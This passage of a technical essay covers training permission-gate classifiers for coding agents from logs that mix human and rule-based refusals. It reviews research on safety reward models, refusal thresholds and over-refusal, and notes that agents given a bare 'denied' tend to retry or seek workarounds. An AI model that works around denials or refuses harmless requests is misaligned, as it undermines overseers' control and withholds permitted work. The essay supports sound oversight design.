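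In a raw log, every entry with the source "deny rule" is a refusal, so the model can predict all of these refusals from the source alone and may predict that a rule would refuse `npm test` too. Replaying the rules over every request solves this problem by adding cases that a rule didn't match. Wrong source fields do more lasting damage. In the earlier SDK example, only 49% of `user_reject` events were human refusals, so setting the source to "person" would bring back much of the rules' influence.

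The text of a rule can be a more useful input than its name. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (Beno, 2026) tested models that judge tool calls against 28 written rules, using 2,643 synthetic calls. When examples and counterexamples were added to the rules, all 23 models compared caught more violations, with gains of 5.5 to 26.1 percentage points, and 21 raised fewer false alarms. One model, Jev 1.14, went from interrupting 31% of harmless actions to 5%, and from catching 89% of violations to 98%. Results were similar on 16 scenarios that Beno wrote later.

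A model that takes the rules as input can follow a new version without retraining. However, it can also misinterpret them, which ordinary code can't, and training it on an old log requires the rules as they were worded at the time.

### One output per source

A network can share most of its layers and have a separate output for each source, like the network that predicted each doctor's grades. The loss adds up one term per source, covering only the requests that source judged:

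loss = Σₛ Σᵢ cross-entropy(*y*ᵢₛ, *h*ₛ(*x*ᵢ))

The inner sum runs over the requests that source *s* judged, and *h*ₛ(*x*) is the predicted chance that *s* would refuse. The shared layers can learn what a command does from every request. But the person's output still depends on only 40 human decisions about pushes. If there are far more rule labels than human ones, the shared layers may mostly learn to recognize the rules' patterns.

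Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, went further and trained two separate models for two kinds of judgment. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback.) Crowdworkers compared pairs of chatbot replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and also marked each reply as safe or unsafe. The helpfulness comparisons trained a reward model *R* in the usual way. The harmlessness data trained a cost model *C*, for which the loss on a pair with a more harmful reply *a* and a less harmful reply *b* is

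loss = −log σ(*C*(*a*) − *C*(*b*)) − log σ(*m*ₐ*C*(*a*)) − log σ(*m*ᵦ*C*(*b*))

Here σ(*z*) is 1 / [1 + exp(−*z*)], and *m* is +1 for a reply marked unsafe and −1 for one marked safe. The first term ranks the two replies. The other two push the cost of unsafe replies above zero and that of safe replies below it, so zero becomes the boundary between safe and unsafe. An ordinary reward model has no such boundary because only the differences between its scores matter. Oversight logs already contain yes-or-no labels like these, since reviewers judge one action at a time.

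The chatbot then trained to maximize the average of *R* − λ*C*, where *R* is the reward and *C* is the cost. The multiplier λ rises while the average cost is above a limit and falls while it is below. A reply with a reward of 3 and a cost of 2 scores 2 when λ is 0.5 and −1 when λ is 2.

Harmful replies fell from 53% to 2.5% over three rounds of training. Those rounds also added prompts designed to expose weaknesses, so we can't attribute the whole drop to the separation. In a closer comparison, crowdworkers gave a single overall preference between the first round's replies. The chatbot trained on those preferences became more helpful, but its harmlessness improved much less. Dai and colleagues also tried seven fixed weights in place of the adjustable λ, and all gave a worse balance. Using an ordinary safety classifier as the cost model was also much less effective, which suggests that yes-or-no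 labels alone may not be enough to train an agent well.

Crowdworkers agreed with each other more often when asked separately about helpfulness (69%) and safety (67%) than when asked a single question (62%). Permission prompts could similarly let people choose between "this is dangerous" and "this isn't what I want".

Later work has kept the separation but questioned the guarantees. *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2024) presents a larger dataset of this kind and reports that separate preferences produce better helpfulness and harmlessness than single ones. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) argues that the original method does not formally guarantee that the finished model stays within its limit. A limit on average cost also lets many harmless actions offset one destructive action. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via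 Rectified Policy Optimization* (2024) instead defines safety for each reply, requiring a cost of zero or less.

### Refusal tokens: choosing thresholds after training

Separate outputs also let a developer adjust one kind of refusal without retraining. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained a chatbot to begin each reply with a special marker. The marker either named one of five refusal categories, such as unsafe or incomplete requests, or indicated that an answer would follow. After training, a developer can lower the probability threshold for a given refusal marker so that the chatbot declines more requests in that category.

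| Model | Harmless requests declined, before and after | F1 score, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Five category markers, threshold lowered for two | 11.6% → 11.9% | 0.935 → 0.946 |
| One marker for all assistant refusals, threshold lowered | 13.3% → 22.8% | 0.940 → 0.938 |

The overall gain in F1 is small, but the chatbot became stricter in the two chosen categories with almost no effect on harmless requests. With a single marker, it became stricter about everything. A gate with separate outputs could similarly become more cautious about actions that people dislike without becoming stricter about badly formatted ones.

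Overlapping categories weaken this control. Jain and colleagues found one category that they could barely suppress, because many of its requests also fit other categories. A chatbot might decline to recommend a stock because it lacks current prices, can't see the user's portfolio or shouldn't give financial advice. Sources overlap similarly when a rule blocks a push that a person would also refuse. The outputs should therefore be independent yes-or-no predictions, one for each source, so that a high score for one doesn't have to lower the others.

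### Rules as code, with the rest learned

In this design the gate refuses any request that matches an active deny rule, and a classifier trained on human decisions scores the rest, so the classifier never has to learn the rules. When training an agent, the developer can likewise calculate a score from the rules and add it to the reward model's score.

Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, used this kind of sum at OpenAI to train chatbots:

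*R*_total = *R*_model + Σᵢ *w*ᵢφᵢ

*R*_model comes from a reward model trained only on helpfulness. Each φᵢ is a feature of the reply, such as the probability that it contains an apology or criticizes the user. A language model estimates these probabilities, so the rules are less exact than a pattern like `git push`. A written policy determines which of two replies should rank higher, and the weights *w*ᵢ minimize

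loss = max(0, 1 + *R*_total(worse) − *R*_total(better))

This loss is zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. If the reward model scores a harmful reply half a point above a polite refusal, the rules have to score the refusal at least 1.5 points above the harmful reply to bring the loss to zero.

The researchers compared this with adding human safety comparisons to the reward model's training data. These are the results of a human evaluation:

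| Training | Replies without forbidden content | Harmless requests answered | F1 score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| Human safety comparisons added | 100% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
| Rule scores added | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The rule-trained chatbot's lead of 1.3 points over the helpfulness-only chatbot could be due to chance, because the two scores have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The difference was much clearer on unsafe requests from real conversations, where 96% of the rule-trained chatbot's replies were free of forbidden content, compared with 69% of the helpfulness-only chatbot's. The chatbot trained on human comparisons was the safest, at 99.8%, but it also refused more requests unnecessarily.

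The researchers first had to correct the human comparison data, because in the initial run the chatbot refused every harmless request in the test set. Safety data made up only 1% of the reward model's training data, but it had three times as many examples where refusing was right as where it was wrong. They added more examples of bad refusals and trained again. Such an imbalance could not arise when they calculated the rule scores directly, because every unnecessary refusal lost points during training.

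The annotators followed the same written policy that the rule scores were based on, so this experiment compares two ways of teaching a policy. It doesn't test how well either method captures what individual users want.

*Hedwig* (Shukla, Feng and Wang, 2026) describes a coding agent that learns a developer's judgments separately from fixed rules. The agent first checks a proposed action against hard constraints, such as "never write to files under config/prod/". A logistic regression with 13 features, such as the size of the change and earlier denials, then estimates whether this developer would approve. In the paper's demonstration, the agent silently approved actions scoring above 0.90, asked about those below 0.20, and approved those in between with a note for later. Each decision by the developer updates the weights. Developers can also withdraw trust from one area of the code without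 erasing everything else the agent has learned.

The evaluation involved 11 write operations. Hedwig, trained on the decisions of an imaginary cautious developer, asked about all four operations that a language-model judge thought required a question, plus two others. Claude Code, given equivalent written instructions, asked about two of the four, not counting its ordinary permission prompts. For a permissive developer, Hedwig asked four unnecessary questions and Claude Code asked none. Shukla and colleagues call the result illustrative because the decisions were synthetic and each condition was run only once.

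Some of Hedwig's learned weights are also hard to explain. By the paper's definition, raising a weight makes automatic approval more likely. Yet the weight on risky types of change rose for the cautious developer, who had denied such changes, and fell for the permissive one. With 15 synthetic decisions and 13 overlapping features, individual weights may mean little. Developers should therefore test such a policy's decisions before relying on its explanations.

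Keeping rules in code also makes it easier to see why a call was refused. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) describes a system that enforced an airline's and a shop's policies on customer-service agents. The system denied 246 calls, 85 of them because the agent hadn't yet checked something or obtained consent. The same call could be correct after the agent had done so, so training a reward model to penalize the call itself would be a mistake. The agents still completed the task in 76.5% of the airline trials with a denial and 82.4% of the shop trials with one, but these figures don't show how many they would have completed without the denials.

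The design inherits every fault in the rules. *The Compiler May Read It, the Agent May Not* (2026) reports 64 rule refusals during seven weeks of research work with a coding agent. In 54 of them, the agent had chained several commands in one line and only one command broke a rule. A typical line changed folder, copied files from another machine and listed the result, but only the copying broke a rule. A model trained on whole lines would learn to treat harmless commands as suspect. Software that splits such lines could refuse just the command that breaks the rule.

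Adding rule scores to a reward can also recreate the reversal that pooled labels caused. Suppose a reward model trained only on people's comparisons gives a push to a separate branch a score of 2, a push to the shared branch 1, and a public upload of the code 0. If the developer subtracts three points for breaking the rule against pushing to the shared branch, that push falls to −2, below the upload. A cost model with a zero point avoids this if it learns from people's refusals that the upload is unacceptable too. The developer should also let the agent stop and ask, and reward that above both the shared push and the upload.

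### Should a person's refusal outrank a rule?

If a user refuses an action that an allow rule permits, the refusal should normally take precedence. The task may take longer, but the user can change their mind. The conflict is harder to resolve when a user would approve an action that a deny rule forbids.

The user often knows more about the case, as with the folder that held the only copy of last week's measurements, and may have the right to decide what happens to the files and the task. Rules are also crude, as the 54 chained commands show, and can stay in place after the reasons for them are gone.

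However, the rule's author could think about the question without a task waiting on the answer. A rule also applies the same way to the 50th prompt as to the first, whereas the testers in Anthropic's study refused fewer dangerous commands later in a session. An employer may also be responsible for customers' or colleagues' data, and one user's consent doesn't cover those people.

Yan's experiment shows that people can be authorized to make a decision and still make it badly. When participants wrote their own rules, 148 actions that went beyond the assigned task still ran. Rules allowed 15 of them automatically, and participants approved the other 133 after an "ask" rule returned the decision to them. Although these approvals were mistakes by the study's standard, Yan notes that they didn't violate the policy, because "ask" leaves the choice to the user.

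A developer should therefore record authority and accuracy separately. Authority comes from ownership, contracts or company policy, and training data can't reveal it, but the developer can measure accuracy. If an automated reviewer catches far more dangerous commands than people do, that is a good reason to have it check people's work. Its accuracy doesn't give it the right to decide whether a client may see an unfinished draft. An employer's ban on pushes is binding even if people would approve 90% of the pushes it stops. That approval rate gives the employer a reason to narrow the ban, but training a model to treat pushes as dangerous would obscure it.

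Weighting refusals by source confuses how binding a rule is with how objectionable the action is. If a developer gives an employer's rule a high weight because it is binding, the classifier rates the action as more objectionable.

Claude Code's settings distinguish several levels of authority. According to Anthropic's guide to configuring auto mode, nobody can override a deny rule in an employer's managed settings. Inside the automated reviewer, "hard" denials apply whatever the user wants, but a listed exception can override a "soft" denial, as can an explicit request for that exact action, such as "force-push this branch" rather than "clean up the repo". A developer's own exception can override an employer's soft denial, so an employer who wants a firm boundary has to use the managed deny rule.

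The agent also needs to know the source of a refusal, because that determines what it may try next. *Anatomy of an Agent Harness* (2026), a guide to the software around agents, warns that a bare "denied" encourages the agent to retry or find a workaround. It recommends a message that names the person, rule or check responsible, states that the action didn't run and, for hard rules, forbids workarounds.

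### Are there enough human refusals?

A model can train on the 9,215 human approvals in the invented log as well as the 285 human refusals. Together they put the overall human refusal rate at 3.0%, with a standard error of about 0.2 percentage points. Adding the 300 rule refusals would not make up for a shortage of human refusals, because they contain no further human decisions about the requests.

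The 285 refusals are a reasonable start for predicting what users generally accept, but far too few for predicting danger. At the rates assumed earlier, only six or seven of them would concern a dangerous action, so the developer would need planted test cases or a model that already recognizes danger. There may be no refusals for one particular person or one rarely used tool.

A small set of labels is more useful for adjusting a capable model than for training a reward model. Mu and colleagues needed only 518 human-labeled replies to tune the instructions for their rule grader. When they cut the reward model's human safety data to the same size, the chatbot became slightly worse at avoiding forbidden content and at answering harmless requests, probably because the boundary was no longer clear from the data. Different annotators labeled the two sets, so the comparison is rough.

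Choosing which cases people label also helps. *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* (joejoe1313, 2025) summarizes a Google Research project that replaced about 100,000 crowd labels with 250 to 450 expert ones. The experts labeled cases near the model's decision boundary, and the resulting model agreed with them more than one trained on the larger set. A developer could similarly ask people about requests with scores near the threshold. Even a short history of one person's decisions can help with personal preferences, as it did when Wu and colleagues predicted data permissions.

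### Testing for a source effect

Overall accuracy can hide large differences between sources, so the developer should measure accuracy separately for each source. A classifier trained on pooled labels gives every push a score of 64%, and with a threshold of 50% it blocks all 100. It agrees with the log on all 60 decisions by the rule but only four of the 40 by people, so its overall accuracy is 64%.

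A repeal test shows whether repealing a rule would remove its effect on the model's scores. The developer trains one model with the rule's refusals and another without them, then compares their scores for matching requests. With pooled labels, the score for a push falls from 64% to 10%. A prediction of what people would decide should barely change. If the rule runs as code, deleting it should change the gate's decisions but not the classifier's scores.

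Matched pairs of cases can detect the influence of a rule's wording. If the classifier scores `git push` very differently from the equivalent `git -C . push`, which the rule misses, it has probably learned the rule's pattern. For a conditional rule, the pair should contain a permitted and a forbidden use of the same tool, such as payments to a known and an unknown recipient. This checks for the tool avoidance that Yu's agents developed.

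Such pairs also improve training. When Jain and colleagues taught a chatbot to decline questions about events after its training data ended, it also began declining about 15% of ordinary trivia questions. Adding one similar but answerable question for each assistant refusal prevented the trivia refusals.

Regression can test many requests at once. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to label the features of chatbot replies, then estimated how many points each feature added to a reward model's score. The estimate for harmlessness rose from −0.85 points before training on a preference dataset to +2.09 afterwards. For an oversight log, the developer could include "matches a deny rule" as a feature alongside people's judgments. If matching requests still score lower than others that people judged the same way, the rule has influenced the score. Disagreement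 with human labels wouldn't show this by itself, since the reward model in that study ranked 26% of pairs the opposite way from the people who labeled them.

Influence functions trace a model's errors to individual training labels. They estimate how a small increase in one example's weight would change the loss on a trusted validation set:

influence of example *i* = −∇*L*_val · *H*⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

Here ∇ℓᵢ describes how the example's loss changes with the model's parameters, ∇*L*_val does the same for the validation loss, and *H* accounts for the curvature of the training loss. A positive result means the label worsens validation performance.

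*Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) applied influence functions to a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It used concise, helpful replies as the validation set to find labels that favored length over quality. People judged 47 of the 100 labels with the most harmful influence to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random labels. The method worked with as few as 50 validation examples, but much less well when the examples came from a different dataset.

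For a gate, the validation set could be human decisions about pushes, ideally including audited ones. The developer would then add up the influence of all labels from each source, because removing just one of 60 identical rule refusals hardly changes the score. Influence estimates assume small changes, so retraining without the suspected group is a more reliable check.

### The designs applied to the 785 refusals

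The invented log has 200 malformed requests, 300 rule refusals and 9,500 human decisions, including 285 refusals.

| Design | Human decisions | Rule refusals | Malformed requests | If a rule is repealed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels only | Train the classifier | Not used | Not used | Nothing to change |
| Weights | Full weight | Reduced weight | Zero weight | Retrain |
| Source as input | Train with source "person" | Train with source "rule", plus replayed cases | Left out | Keep the source set to "person" |
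| Separate outputs | Train the person's output | Train the rules' output, plus replayed cases | Train a validity output | Retrain or ignore the rules' output |
| Rules as code | Train the classifier | Check that the code reproduces them | Stopped by the format check | Delete the rule |

Giving the rule refusals a weight of 0.1 raises the average predicted refusal rate across the whole log only from 3.0% to 3.3%, but the increase falls entirely on the kinds of request that rules stop. For the pushes, for example, the predicted rate rises from 10% to 22%.

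A classifier trained only on human labels is fitted to the same 9,500 decisions whether or not the rules also run as code. Without the rules, it would approve most pushes to the shared branch, including on teams that banned them. If the rules run alongside it, they block the banned pushes, so the classifier only has to estimate what people think of a push.

The 300 rule refusals are still useful in that design. Reviewers can judge a random sample of them, and the developer can add those judgments to the human training data with the appropriate weights. The rest can be test cases whenever somebody edits a rule. If the developer also trains the agent, the current rules can score its attempts directly, as long as the training tasks include permitted uses of every tool the rules restrict.
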